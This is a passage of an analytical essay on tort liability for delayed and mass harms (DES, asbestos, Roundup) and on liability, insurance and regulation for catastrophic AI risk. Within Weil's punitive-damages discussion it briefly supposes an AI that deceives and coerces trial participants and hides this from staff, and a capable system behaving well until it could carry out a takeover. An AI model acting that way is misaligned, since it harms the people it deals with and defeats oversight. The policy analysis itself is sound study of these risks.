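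Under market-share liability, a company pays roughly the total cost of the injuries it caused, even if it pays the wrong amount in individual cases. Suppose DES caused 1,000 injuries that cost $1 million each, and a company sold a tenth of the pills. It probably caused about 100 of them, at a total cost of $100 million. If it pays a tenth of the damages in all 1,000 cases, it also pays $100 million.

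New York's highest court took this reasoning further in Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly (1989). It used shares of the national market so that courts would not have to work out what each town's pharmacies had stocked. It also made a company pay even if the company could prove that a particular mother had taken another company's pills. The court based liability on the risk each company had created for the public, which makes the payments resemble a tax paid to victims. The court also upheld a 1986 law that gave DES daughters another year to sue. New York had previously counted the time limit from exposure, so many women had lost their claims before they knew they were ill.

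Courts in Illinois, Iowa and Missouri rejected market-share liability because it makes companies pay without proof that they harmed the claimant. Market-share liability also wouldn't help the injured chatbot users. Every DES pill came from some manufacturer, so the manufacturers' shares together account for all the harm. But 99 percent of the injuries in the chatbot example would have happened without the release, and no company caused them.

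### Karen Enright and the next generation

Karen Enright's grandmother took DES in 1959, while pregnant with Karen's mother. The drug allegedly damaged the mother's reproductive system, causing Karen to be born prematurely in 1981, with cerebral palsy. Karen sued, but New York's highest court rejected her claim in Enright v. Eli Lilly (1991), while letting her mother's claim continue.

Ten years earlier, the court had refused to let a child sue a hospital for damaging his mother's uterus before he was conceived, and it saw no reason to treat drug companies differently. It feared that "the rippling effects of DES exposure may extend for generations" and thought judges had to keep liability within manageable limits, so it allowed claims only from people who took the drug or were exposed to it in the womb. It also worried that unlimited liability would discourage companies from selling useful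 medicines. It thought regulation and claims from those directly exposed were enough to make companies careful.

Whether that is enough depends on how much of the harm reaches the later generation. Suppose, using invented figures, that a drug does $100 million of harm to daughters and $40 million to their children, and earns its maker $120 million. If the company has to pay only the daughters, it makes $20 million and sells the drug. If it had to pay their children too, it would lose $20 million and would not sell it. The court's rule is easy to apply, but it excludes people because of when they were conceived, even if, like Karen, they can name the drug and explain how it hurt them.

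### The Manville trust

Asbestos raised the different problem of how to leave money for people who were not yet ill. Mesothelioma usually appears 20 to 50 years after someone breathes the fibres. Johns-Manville, once the largest American asbestos company, faced about 16,500 lawsuits when it filed for bankruptcy in 1982 and expected many more. In an ordinary bankruptcy, the people who had already sued would have divided whatever the company had. The judge appointed a lawyer, Leon Silverman, to negotiate for people who would fall ill later, and the company eventually put money and shares into a trust for both groups.

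The trust opened in 1988 and paid claims in full. Its planners had expected between 83,000 and 100,000 claims over its whole life. More than that arrived within a few years, and by 1990 the trust was almost out of cash. Judges stopped most payments while lawyers negotiated new rules. Since 1995 the trust has paid only a percentage of each claim's value, and it adjusts that percentage as its forecasts change.

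| Period | Percentage paid | Payment on a $350,000 claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 to 1990 | 100% | $350,000 |
| From 1995 | 10% | $35,000 |
| From 2001 | 5% | $17,500 |
| From 2008 | 7.5% | $26,250 |
| By the early 2020s | 5.1% | $17,850 |

The trust now values a typical mesothelioma claim at $350,000. Someone who fell ill in 2001 collected far less than someone with a similar claim in 1989, even though Silverman had negotiated for the 2001 claimant and others who were not yet ill. A representative can demand a fair share for future victims, but that share is of little use if everyone underestimates how many victims there will be and the money has already gone to earlier claimants. Paying all claimants a low percentage of their claims' value spreads the shortfall from such an underestimate among them.

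In 1994 Congress used the Manville trust as the model for section 524(g) of the US Bankruptcy Code, which applies only to asbestos. The bankruptcy court can direct all present and future asbestos claims against a company to a trust, which frees the company from them. The court must appoint a representative for people who may claim later, and it must find that the trust will probably treat similar claims in much the same way, whenever they arrive. At least 75 percent of the present claimants who vote must accept the plan. Future claimants have no vote, so they depend on their representative to protect their interests.

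### Why the Supreme Court rejected the Amchem class

Twenty asbestos companies tried to settle future claims without going bankrupt. In 1993 they and a group of lawyers filed a lawsuit and its settlement on the same day. The settlement would have bound everyone, possibly millions of people, who had been exposed to asbestos through their own or a relative's work and had not yet sued.

In Amchem Products v. Windsor (1997), the Supreme Court held that a group of people exposed to asbestos could not settle their claims as a single class. They had breathed fibres from different products for different lengths of time, some of them smoked, and different state laws applied to them. The court's other main objection was that the same representatives had bargained for people with conflicting interests. People who were already ill wanted large payments immediately, while people who were still healthy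 needed a fund that would last and keep up with inflation. The settlement included no adjustment for inflation. The court also doubted that any notice could reach people who did not know they had been exposed, or who saw no reason to care, but it did not decide the case on that point.

The ruling still allowed some settlements with future victims. Later lawyers took it to suggest that healthy people needed their own representatives, and the lawyers who drafted the Roundup settlement tried to meet that requirement.

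### The terms of the Roundup settlement

Monsanto began selling Roundup, a weedkiller based on the chemical glyphosate, in 1974. When Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018, it took on a growing number of lawsuits from people with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer. Bayer denies that glyphosate causes the disease. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, called glyphosate "probably carcinogenic" in 2015, while the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considers it unlikely to cause cancer. Iowa Public Radio's *A judge approves Bayer's $7 billion nationwide Roundup settlement* (2026) notes that a journal has since retracted a widely cited study supporting glyphosate's safety because of concerns about the authors' independence.

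Even if Bayer is wrong, proof is difficult. In 2019 Luoping Zhang and her colleagues combined earlier studies and found that the most heavily exposed people had a 41 percent higher risk of the disease. If glyphosate caused all of that increase, the probability of causation would be 29 percent, well short of the usual standard. Claimants needed other evidence to persuade a jury, and juries disagreed. By February 2026, more than 125,000 people had sued, but only 24 cases had reached a verdict. Claimants had won 11 of them and Monsanto 13.

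These counts come from Motley Rice's *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2026), which sets out the deal that lawyers filed in a St. Louis court on 17 February 2026 as King v. Monsanto. Monsanto agreed to pay up to $7.25 billion:

- $1 billion in two instalments in 2026.
- $5.25 billion in 16 yearly payments, which fall from $550 million to $250 million.
- Up to $1 billion more over another four years, mainly for farm workers and other occupational users whose claims are still unpaid.

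Monsanto pays the money slowly and without interest. If the first $1 billion counts at face value and the yearly payments start a year later, the $7.25 billion is worth about $5.8 billion today at a discount rate of 3 percent, and about $4.6 billion at 7 percent. But slow payment also protects people who fall ill later. The administrator can spend each year's money only as it comes in, so early claimants cannot empty the fund as they did at Manville. Monsanto must also keep $1 billion in reserve in case it goes bankrupt.

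The class includes people in the United States who were exposed to Roundup before 17 February 2026 and had some reason to know it, such as having bought it or watched someone spray it. It excludes several groups, including people with cases pending in the main federal litigation. A diagnosis can qualify up to 16 years after final approval, according to ClassAction.org's *$7.25B Roundup Settlement Proposed to End Litigation Over Allegations Weed Killer Causes Non-Hodgkin Lymphoma*. The court's notice describes a delay of 10 to 15 years between exposure and illness, according to AAP's *Court Authorizes Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement for Farmers, Landscapers and Others Exposed to Weed Killers*. The 16-year limit fits that delay, but anyone whose cancer takes 25 years to appear will probably miss the deadline.

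Payments depend on how someone used Roundup, their age at diagnosis and how aggressive the cancer is. Farm Policy News gives these averages from the Associated Press:

| Claimant | Average payment |
|---|---|
| Farm, industrial or turf worker with long exposure, under 60, aggressive cancer | $165,000 |
| Home user aged 60 to 77, less aggressive cancer | $20,000 |
| Anyone aged 78 or older at diagnosis | $10,000 |

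These payments work a little like proportional liability. Many people with non-Hodgkin lymphoma would have developed it anyway, and the settlement pays modest sums to a large group without determining whose cancer Roundup caused.

### Who bargained for people who were still healthy

The settlement divides the class by whether doctors had diagnosed the disease by 4 March 2026, when the court gave preliminary approval. Two men without cancer, Michael Merx and Robert Koehler, represent those who may get it later. They have their own lawyers, Eric Holland and Michael Ketchmark. Holland said the deal "provides compensation in a predictable manner" (Pamela King, *Court approves $7B Roundup cancer settlement*, 2026).

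This is more than future victims had in Amchem, but the two groups' lawyers are not fully separate. In the agreement that Motley Rice published, Holland and Ketchmark also represent the class as a whole, alongside the four lawyers for people already ill. All six are paid from the same fund, so each has a reason to want the settlement approved.

Other lawyers attacked the deal on behalf of claimants who wanted to leave it. Keller Postman's *Objections to Class Action Settlement Agreement and Preliminary Approval Order* (2026) argued that the conflict remained, because healthy representatives had helped to negotiate a fixed sum that sick people would share. If more people fall ill than expected, Monsanto pays no more, and the claimants bear the loss. The objectors also argued that no one can notify people who cannot be identified. Someone who sprayed a neighbour's drive once in 2010 may not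 remember it, and is even less likely to keep a legal notice about it for 15 years.

Their claim that the deal binds many people "who have not been conceived" is overstated, because anyone exposed before February 2026 had already been conceived by then. Someone conceived later could enter the class only by claiming as a relative, for instance over the loss of a parent.

Class members could leave until 4 June 2026, but they had to provide a handwritten signature, a copy of a photo ID and medical information. If more than 650 people left, Monsanto could reduce its payments for each of them who sued, which could leave less money for those who stayed. For a farm worker in the best-paid group who sued, the deduction would start at about $165,000 and reach about $495,000 once the lawsuit was well advanced.

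Vince Chhabria, the judge who oversees most of the federal cases, had already refused a $2 billion deal for future claims in 2021. Greenwald, Quigley and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Motion of MDL Co-Lead Counsel and Wave 10 Plaintiffs*, asked him to intervene again. They complained that even the best-paid home users would get an average of $40,000 before legal fees and medical debts, while Amchem had offered $20,000 to $200,000 for cancer in 1990s dollars. Prices have roughly doubled since then. But the comparison is not quite fair, because asbestos causes most mesothelioma, while the link between Roundup and lymphoma is much weaker.

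Greenwald and colleagues, who opposed the settlement on behalf of people already injured, also told Chhabria that they could not speak for future victims, the people it would bind for longest. They said their existing clients' interests might conflict with those of people not yet ill, and suggested that he appoint someone else to represent that group.

### Durnell and the final approval

The strongest claim against Monsanto had been that it failed to warn people about cancer. On 25 June 2026, three weeks after the deadline for leaving the class, the US Supreme Court rejected that claim seven to two in Monsanto v. Durnell. John Durnell had won his case before a Missouri jury. According to KCUR's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto over Missouri man in fight over Roundup* (2026), Justice Kavanaugh reasoned that federal pesticide law bars states from adding to the label the EPA requires, and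 that a jury award for a missing warning would add to it. Justice Jackson objected that a cancer warning would not conflict with federal law and that the ruling left Durnell "without a remedy".

National Law Review's *SCOTUS* explains that the decision applies at least where the EPA has itself evaluated the risk. People can still argue that Roundup's design was defective or that Monsanto was negligent. But Bergeson & Campbell's *Court Approves Second Roundup® (Glyphosate) Settlement* (2026) reports that in October a Missouri jury unanimously rejected such claims in the first Roundup trial after Durnell. Class members could still collect, but anyone who had left the class to sue over the label had lost their best argument.

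Judge Timothy Boyer gave the settlement final approval on 20 November 2026. WFTV's *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer over claims Roundup weed killer* reported that he found the payments "fair and adequate" and saw a risk that Bayer would otherwise have sought bankruptcy protection. He allowed $600 million for lawyers' fees. Most payments must wait until any appeals are over. People already diagnosed have 180 days after final approval to register, according to the official website, Weed Killer Class Settlement (2026). People diagnosed later don't need to register now, and usually have six years from their diagnosis to claim.

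Bill Billings, an Iowa man who says he used Roundup almost daily during the growing season, learned in 2024 that he had an aggressive lymphoma. He told Iowa Public Radio that he did not see the settlement as a win for people like him, since he had lost a year of work to the disease. If a court had valued his loss at $1 million, the highest average payment would have covered only about a sixth of it.

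### Could the prospect of paying have changed the decision?

| | DES | Asbestos (Manville) | Roundup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing at choice time | Daughters in the womb or not yet conceived, and their children | Workers not yet hired, or not yet ill | Users not yet exposed, or not yet ill |
| Who spoke for them | The daughters, once they were ill | A lawyer the bankruptcy court appointed | Two healthy class members and their lawyers |
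| What they received | Awards and settlements in individual cases; nothing for Karen Enright | Full payment at first, then 5 to 10 percent | Averages of $10,000 to $165,000, mostly still to be paid |
| Effect on the original decision | Probably very little | Some executives knew of the danger, but went on selling | Probably little in 1974, more in recent years |

A California court introduced market-share liability nine years after doctors stopped giving DES to pregnant women, so no company could have allowed for it when deciding to sell the drug. Even a company that foresaw injuries could have expected most victims' claims to fail for lack of records. The ruling could influence only other companies, including makers of new drugs, by showing them that a shared formula might no longer protect them from liability.

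Asbestos executives had more warning. In 1935 the president of another asbestos company wrote to Johns-Manville's lawyer, "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are," and the lawyer agreed. For decades, few sick workers won more than small payments. The first major ruling holding manufacturers liable to such a worker came in 1973. A company that expects victims to sue only if they learn the cause can protect itself by keeping the cause quiet as well as by making the product safer. A tax on each ton of asbestos would have given companies less reason for secrecy once the rate was fixed, though they would still have had a reason to hide evidence that might raise it.

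The delay weakens liability even for an honest company. In June 2020 Bayer agreed to pay about $10.9 billion for Roundup claims. In 1974 that sum would have been worth about $59 million to a company that discounted at 12 percent, or about $2.8 billion to one that discounted at 3 percent. Nobody at Monsanto in 1974 could have known the amount or the date.

However, a company decides every year whether to keep selling a product, and it makes the later decisions closer in time to the lawsuits. Courthouse News' *Roundup settlement of up to $45 million wins final approval* reports that Bayer took glyphosate out of the Roundup it sells for American lawns and gardens to prevent future litigation, while insisting that the product was safe. Bayer also considered withdrawing glyphosate from American farms. Claims from people harmed long ago can therefore protect future users. But if glyphosate is as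 safe as Bayer believes, the lawsuits led the company to replace it without improving anyone's health, and the replacement may be worse.

The settlement has weakened that pressure for the farm product, which is still sold. WFTV reported that Gerson Smoger, a lawyer who opposed the deal, told the court that it "kept the product that they were exposed to on the market." People first exposed after 17 February 2026 are outside the class and keep the right to sue, but since Durnell they cannot sue over the missing cancer warning unless the EPA's position changes. A farm worker who starts spraying glyphosate this spring and falls ill in 2040 will get none of the $7.25 billion, and Bayer has less reason than it had a year ago to expect him to sue successfully.

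## Catastrophes after which no one can collect

If the farm worker won his case in 2040, Bayer could probably pay him. But a company can cause harm that costs far more than its assets are worth, leaving victims who win in court to collect almost nothing. A large enough catastrophe could leave no working court, or nobody alive to sue.

### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call people or companies judgment-proof if they cannot pay the damages they owe. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explained that someone with $30,000 treats the risk of a $100,000 liability just like the risk of a $30,000 one, because he loses everything he owns either way. An electricity company with $100 million might therefore build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on safety.

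Shavell found that this problem is less severe when people are liable only for negligence, meaning too little care. In an invented example, the man with $30,000 can pay $2,000 for a precaution that cuts the chance of a $100,000 accident from 10 percent to 5 percent. The precaution prevents $5,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, which makes him pay however careful he was, it reduces his expected liability by only $1,500, so he skips it. Under a negligence rule, taking the precaution frees him from liability and saves him $3,000, so he buys it.

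He also has little reason to insure himself. If he bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses he would never have to bear. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines what happens when a government makes insurance compulsory. A person with $100,000 in assets and a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm expects to pay $1,000. If he must buy $500,000 of cover, his premium is $5,000, which gives him a stronger reason to avoid an activity that isn't worth the risk.

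Compulsory insurance can make a person more careful if the insurer can check his precautions, because it will then charge him less for taking them. If it can't check them, he pays the same premium however careless he is and the insurer pays for the accident, so he may become less careful than he was without insurance.

### Victims who are alive at choice time

The gap can be much wider for AI. Suppose an AI firm with $50 billion in assets wants to release a system that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, the cost of a million deaths at $10 million each. The expected harm is $100 million. But the firm can lose only its $50 billion, so its expected loss is $500,000. A precaution that halved the risk would be worth $50 million to the public and $250,000 to the firm. If the catastrophe would do $20 trillion of harm, the firm's expected loss would stay the same.

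Like the families in the earlier example of a burst dam, most of the people who would die are alive when the firm decides and could value the risk today. Bargaining is hard for the usual reason that there are so many of them, each with little at stake. An expected cost of $100 million is little more than a cent for each of the world's 8 billion people. A claim afterwards would be of little use, because even if the firm handed over everything it owned, each victim's family would receive $50,000 instead of $10 million.

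In the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, the law professor said he understood the largest insurance policies to stop at about $10 billion, enough to cover about 1,000 deaths. He also considers a risk uninsurable if the harm would disrupt society so badly that courts stopped working. The extreme case is human extinction.

US law on compensation for deaths makes this worse. In almost every state, relatives can sue for what they lose and the estate can sue for what the victim suffered before dying, but nobody can claim for the value of the life to the person who lost it. If a court applied these rules literally, the damages for a quick and painless human extinction would be zero. Weil doesn't expect any court to go that far, but he expects them to undervalue harms that consist mainly of deaths.

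### Weil's near-miss damages

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposed charging firms for the risk of a catastrophe while they can still pay. His plan starts with strict liability, which applies even to people who were careful. Under the usual negligence rule, a claimant must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, which is difficult when nobody knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe. Courts also rarely ask whether a careful person should have avoided the activity altogether. Weil would treat releasing such systems like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which are already subject to strict liability.

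He would also require developers to carry insurance, with more cover for more dangerous systems. A developer could release a system only if an insurer agreed to sell it a policy or its investors provided enough money to cover the risk. This would help when a firm's managers don't believe in the danger, because a more cautious company would also have to approve the risk.

Neither step makes a firm pay for harm too large to insure. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes using punitive damages for that, which courts award on top of compensation. Weil imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a dangerous new drug. It has trouble recruiting people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them and hides this from the staff. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each and sue. The system has shown that it will deceive people to reach its goal, and a similar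 system with more ambitious goals might have done far more damage. If releasing the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost was $2 billion, so Weil would give each participant another $20 million in punitive damages.

The firm would expect to pay that $2 billion only if the near miss was certain to happen. If it had a 1 in 100 chance, the firm would expect to pay $20 million. To make the firm bear the full expected cost, a court has to divide that cost by the chance of the near miss:

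award per near miss = expected cost of the catastrophe ÷ chance of the near miss

Suppose the firm with $50 billion has a 1 in 100 chance of a near miss that reveals the same fault as the $10 trillion catastrophe. The award for the near miss should be the catastrophe's expected harm divided by that chance, or $100 million ÷ 0.01 = $10 billion, which the firm can afford. The firm's expected payment is then $100 million, so a precaution that halves both risks saves it $50 million, the same amount it saves the public.

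### Precautions against the wrong failure

Preventing a near miss may do little to prevent the catastrophe. Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula that takes this into account:

S = N × (C_P ÷ C_T) × (E_P ÷ E_A)

- S is the punitive award to one claimant.
- N is the expected cost of harm too large to compensate.
- C_P is the claimant's own loss, and C_T is all the compensable harm that the firm's decision could be expected to cause.
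- E_P measures how far precautions against the claimant's injury also reduce the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if halving one halves the other, and 0.2 if halving the injury risk cuts the catastrophic risk by only 10 percent.
- E_A is the average of that measure across all the compensable harms.

Suppose the system has a 1 in 100 chance of deceiving people and a 1 in 100 chance of miscalculating drug doses, and either failure would do $50 million of harm. Precautions against deception score 1 and those against dosing errors score 0.2, so the average is 0.6. Under the formula, damages would be about $8.3 billion for the deception and $1.7 billion for the dosing error. The firm still expects to pay $100 million in total, but most of that is for deception, the failure more closely connected with the catastrophe.

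C_T has to be the harm expected when the firm made its decision. Weil defines it that way but also suggests estimating it from the harm the system has actually done. In the case with a single type of near miss, this estimate would reduce the award from $10 billion to $100 million, and the firm would expect to pay only $1 million.

### Firms that suppress the warning

Weil told Filan he worried that a firm facing such awards might train its system to avoid the small failures that lead to lawsuits, while leaving the chance of a catastrophe unchanged. His formula offers some protection because the award rises as near misses become rarer, but only until the award exceeds what the firm can pay.

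| Chance of a near miss | Award needed | Firm can pay | Firm's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | $10 billion | $100 million |
| 1 in 500 | $50 billion | $50 billion | $100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion | $50 billion | $50 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 trillion | $50 billion | $5 million |

The catastrophe is equally likely in every row. Once near misses are rarer than 1 in 500, the firm saves money by making them even rarer. Another $10 billion of insurance cover would move this threshold only to 1 in 600.

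Weil makes the same point with ratios in *Your AI Breaks It?*. With 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount, but with only 10, they can cover only 10 times that amount. He replies that the plan can work with few near misses, or none, as long as firms expect that one is likely enough. That helps if the threat of punitive damages leads firms to make their systems safer, but not if the danger gives no warning. For example, a system capable enough to plan a takeover might behave well until it could succeed.

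Weil sees no strong reason to think warnings will be rare, since many systems would be too weak or too impatient to wait. But he accepts that liability would fail if warnings were rare, and he would then consider requiring official approval before release, as for new medicines. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) adds that developers might move to countries with weaker rules, and that government officials respond less to lawsuits than companies do.

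### Whether courts could set the award

A jury would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Weil replies that a regulator deciding how strict to be faces the same problem, usually with less information, because a jury acts after a particular system has failed in a particular way. That failure can help experts decide which possible causes of catastrophe to investigate. But the jury should use the risk that a reasonable person would have estimated when the firm released the system, without raising it just because something later went wrong.

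He also argues that juries only have to be right on average. If some awards are too high and others too low, a firm deciding whether to release a system will still expect to pay about the right amount. This holds only if the firm can afford the high awards. Suppose the correct award is $10 billion, but nine juries in ten award nothing and the tenth awards $100 billion. The average is right, but a firm with $50 billion would expect to pay only $5 billion.

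Existing law is another obstacle. US courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to award many times the compensation, while Weil's drug-trial award is 200 times. He thinks state courts could change the malice-or-recklessness requirement but probably won't, so he looks to legislation. A statute could also warn firms in advance, which might ease the US Supreme Court's concern about punishing people without fair notice. But he acknowledges that statutes on this kind of liability almost always make suing harder.

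### Which AI risks insurers can cover

Weil's plan also depends on what insurers are willing to sell. In 1982 Berliner set out the standard tests for whether a risk is insurable. Losses should occur at random, with a predictable average cost and a limited maximum, and the premium should be acceptable to both sides. Insurers also need enough information about their customers to tell good risks from bad ones. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) adapts these tests to AI and sorts threats by how insurance policies treat them. A policy may explicitly cover an AI risk, exclude it, or not mention AI at all. In the last case the insurer has a "silent" exposure, which means it may have to pay for losses it didn't consider when it set the premium.

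The 500 injuries from the chatbot release would pass most of Berliner's tests if the injured users could prove their cases. The $10 trillion catastrophe fails because of its size and because insurers have no past claims from which to calculate a premium. Insurers normally rely on only a few customers making claims in any year, but a fault in a widely used AI model could affect thousands of customers on the same day.

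Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability can raise the cost of insurance so much that it hurts the people it is meant to protect. A stricter rule could therefore make the compulsory part of Weil's plan harder to carry out, even for ordinary injuries.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes government support to guard against insurers suddenly withdrawing cover. Its model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs liability for American nuclear accidents. Ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government comes after that. This arrangement helped utilities get the insurance they needed to build plants, and it has earned the government a modest surplus. But the two private layers would cover less than 0.2 percent of a $10 trillion catastrophe.

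Weil rejects this model for AI because a limit on liability gives a company no reason to reduce harm above the limit. He says the model may work for nuclear power because regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, whereas nobody knows how to make very capable AI systems safe.

Firms may expect a rescue even without a formal promise. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) discusses "charity hazard", the risk that people take less care or buy less insurance because they expect help after a disaster. For AI, this would require a disaster large enough to bring an emergency response and an industry so important that the government felt obliged to save it. After the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, the companies responsible relied on government emergency services, though they may eventually have repaid the cost.

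### Trout's state insurer

If the government will probably help after a disaster, it could charge AI developers for that help beforehand. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory scheme in which the state promises to cover catastrophic losses and each developer pays a fee, based on risk, before training a large model. Nuclear operators, by contrast, paid a fee based only on a plant's maximum power, so they could not lower it by running the plant more safely.

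In the invented case, the developer would pay $100 million whether or not a near miss ever happened and whether or not the firm could survive a huge award. A precaution that halved the risk would save the firm $50 million, provided the people who set the fee recognised its value.

A government agency would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be, and respondents to a yearly survey would estimate how likely it was. Developers would take part because they know things about their own systems that the government doesn't. Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum to encourage honest answers. Each respondent gives an estimate and predicts what the others will answer, and the method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. If respondents predict on average that 20 percent will choose a risk above 1 in 1,000, and 30 percent do, everyone who chose it earns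 a bonus. In theory, each person does best by answering honestly if they expect most of the others to do the same.

A developer could still gain more from a lower fee than from the bonus. Trout suggests much larger bonuses, or leaving a developer's answers out of the calculation of its own fee. Leaving them out might tempt a developer to exaggerate the risk so that its rivals pay more. Developers might also agree with each other to report low risks, so he would fine collusion, reward people who exposed it and make sure most respondents were independent experts.

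Honest experts can still all be wrong. An insurer that charges too little for car accidents finds out from its claims, but years without a catastrophe would show very little about whether a 1 in 100,000 estimate was right. Trout acknowledges that the survey method needs more testing but argues that it would use private information better than courts would. He also thinks a fee would make it clearer to firms what to fix, whereas firms threatened with near-miss damages might spend the money on lawyers instead of safety.

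He would return some of the fees to developers as support for safety research, giving more to projects that several of them help fund. Under the matching formula he recommends, a project that received $1 million from each of four developers would end up with $16 million. One that received $4 million from a single developer would get nothing extra.

A government that promises to cover losses can borrow and tax far more than a company can earn, but Trout notes that it would also be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay damages, after an existential catastrophe. For that risk, the scheme works only as a corrective tax and provides no insurance. For smaller risks, Trout favors compulsory private insurance, because insurers have a reason to study the dangers and demand safer designs (*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, 2024).

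### Jones on what present people would pay

Longtermists want to prevent human extinction mainly for the sake of future people. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asked how much Americans should spend to prevent it if they cared only about their own lives. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US output per person (about $85,000). For comparison, he notes that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3 percent.

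How much to spend also depends on how much safety the money buys. In the main case of his March 2025 version, Jones assumed:

- a 1 percent chance of extinction, which comes at the end of ten years;
- that spending can remove at most half of this risk;
- that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part;
- no weight for future generations.

In his model, optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which would reduce the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. He then changed one assumption at a time.

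| Change to the main case | Recommended spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5 percent | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2 percent | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| Risk comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts, equal in number to people alive today | 29.5% |

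Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different combinations of assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in about a third, usually because the risk was small and the money did little to reduce it.

These recommendations appear to be too high. By Jones's own estimate, eliminating all the removable risk is worth about 60 percent of one year's income, or $34,000 to someone who consumes $56,000 a year. Paying 15.8 percent a year for ten years would cost that person about $88,000 and eliminate only two-thirds of the removable risk. The model seems to include the benefit of ten years' spending but the cost of only one. If all ten years of costs are included, the first dollar buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend in the main case is zero.

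Counting future people matters more in the corrected calculation. Jones assumes that counting one future generation would triple the value at stake, which raises the return on the first dollar to about $1.25 and makes some spending worthwhile. Extinction would prevent these people from ever living, so counting them also requires a view on whether it is bad for possible people never to exist.

A higher risk can justify the spending even when only people already alive are counted. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At 5 percent, with his other assumptions unchanged, the first dollar buys them about $2.10 worth of safety. An AI firm that can lose only its own assets still has little reason to spend that dollar. Jones suggests studying whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

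## Rules, trustees and staged release

A government that wants more safety than an AI firm would choose to pay for can restrict the firm's decision directly. It can limit the risk, appoint a trustee to object on behalf of future people, or require a test and official approval before release. None of these measures needs a victim who can put a value on the harm or sue over it later. The government sets the limit without the victim's valuation, the trustee stands in for the victim's consent, and the test and approval prevent some of the injuries that would otherwise lead to claims.

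### When a limit does better than a price

A regulator who wants a factory to pollute less can charge for each ton of pollution and let the factory decide how much to cut, or order it to cut a fixed amount. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), pointed out that a regulator who knew everything could get the same result either way, because in the standard case every limit has a matching price. The choice matters only when the regulator is uncertain, for example about how much the cuts will cost.

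In an invented example, a regulator expects the 100th ton to cost a factory $100 to avoid, and each ton to cost $1 more than the one before. The true cost of each ton is equally likely to be $20 higher or $20 lower, and only the factory knows which. If the regulator orders the factory to avoid 100 tons, it does so whatever the cost. If the regulator instead charges $100 per ton, the factory avoids 80 tons when costs are high and 120 when they are low.

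Whether the price or the limit works better depends on how the harm changes from one ton to the next. If every ton does $100 of harm, the price leads the factory to avoid the right amount. But suppose that avoiding the 100th ton prevents $100 of harm and each further ton prevents $3 less than the one before. The best amount to avoid is then 95 tons when the factory's costs are high and 105 when they are low. The limit misses the best amount by 5 tons in either case, while the price misses it by 15.

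| Harm prevented by each extra ton | Average loss with a $100 price | Average loss with a 100-ton limit |
|---|---|---|
| Always $100 | $0 | $200 |
| Falls by $3 with each ton | $450 | $50 |

Weitzman's formula gives the difference between the two losses:

advantage of the price = σ² × (C″ + B″) ÷ (2 × C″²)

- σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about costs, here 20², or 400.
- C″ is how fast the cost of avoiding another ton rises, here 1.
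- B″ is how fast the benefit of avoiding another ton changes, here 0 in the first case and −3 in the second.

The price is $200 better in the first case and $400 worse in the second. A limit therefore suits harms with a sharp threshold, such as the point at which pollution makes a river unfit for swimming. A price has an advantage when many different factories pollute, because those that can cut pollution cheaply will cut more.

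The regulator's uncertainty about the harm does not appear in the formula because, to a close approximation, it makes a price and a limit worse by the same amount. The exception is when harm and cost tend to rise together, which favours the limit. Not knowing what a harm is worth to its victims therefore gives no reason by itself to prefer a limit to a price, even if the victims are absent when the regulator decides.

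Kaplow and Shavell (2002) argued in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* that limits do better than taxes in Weitzman's analysis only because he compares them with a tax that charges the same rate for every ton. A government could instead charge more per ton as pollution increases, so that the tax on each ton equals the harm that ton is expected to do. The factory in the second case would then avoid 95 or 105 tons, as it should. Kaplow and Shavell described a limit as an extreme tax, zero up to the permitted amount and prohibitive beyond it, and there is no reason to expect harm to follow that pattern.

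Weitzman had conceded that he had no principled reason to leave out such taxes. He compared a single price with a single limit because both are simple, familiar and often contrasted. He also defended some limits on practical grounds. Pollution seeping into the ground from an open-pit mine is hard to measure, but an inspector can check whether the mine has installed the required equipment. Checking whether the chatbot firm had run a safety test would likewise be far easier than counting the 500 extra injuries.

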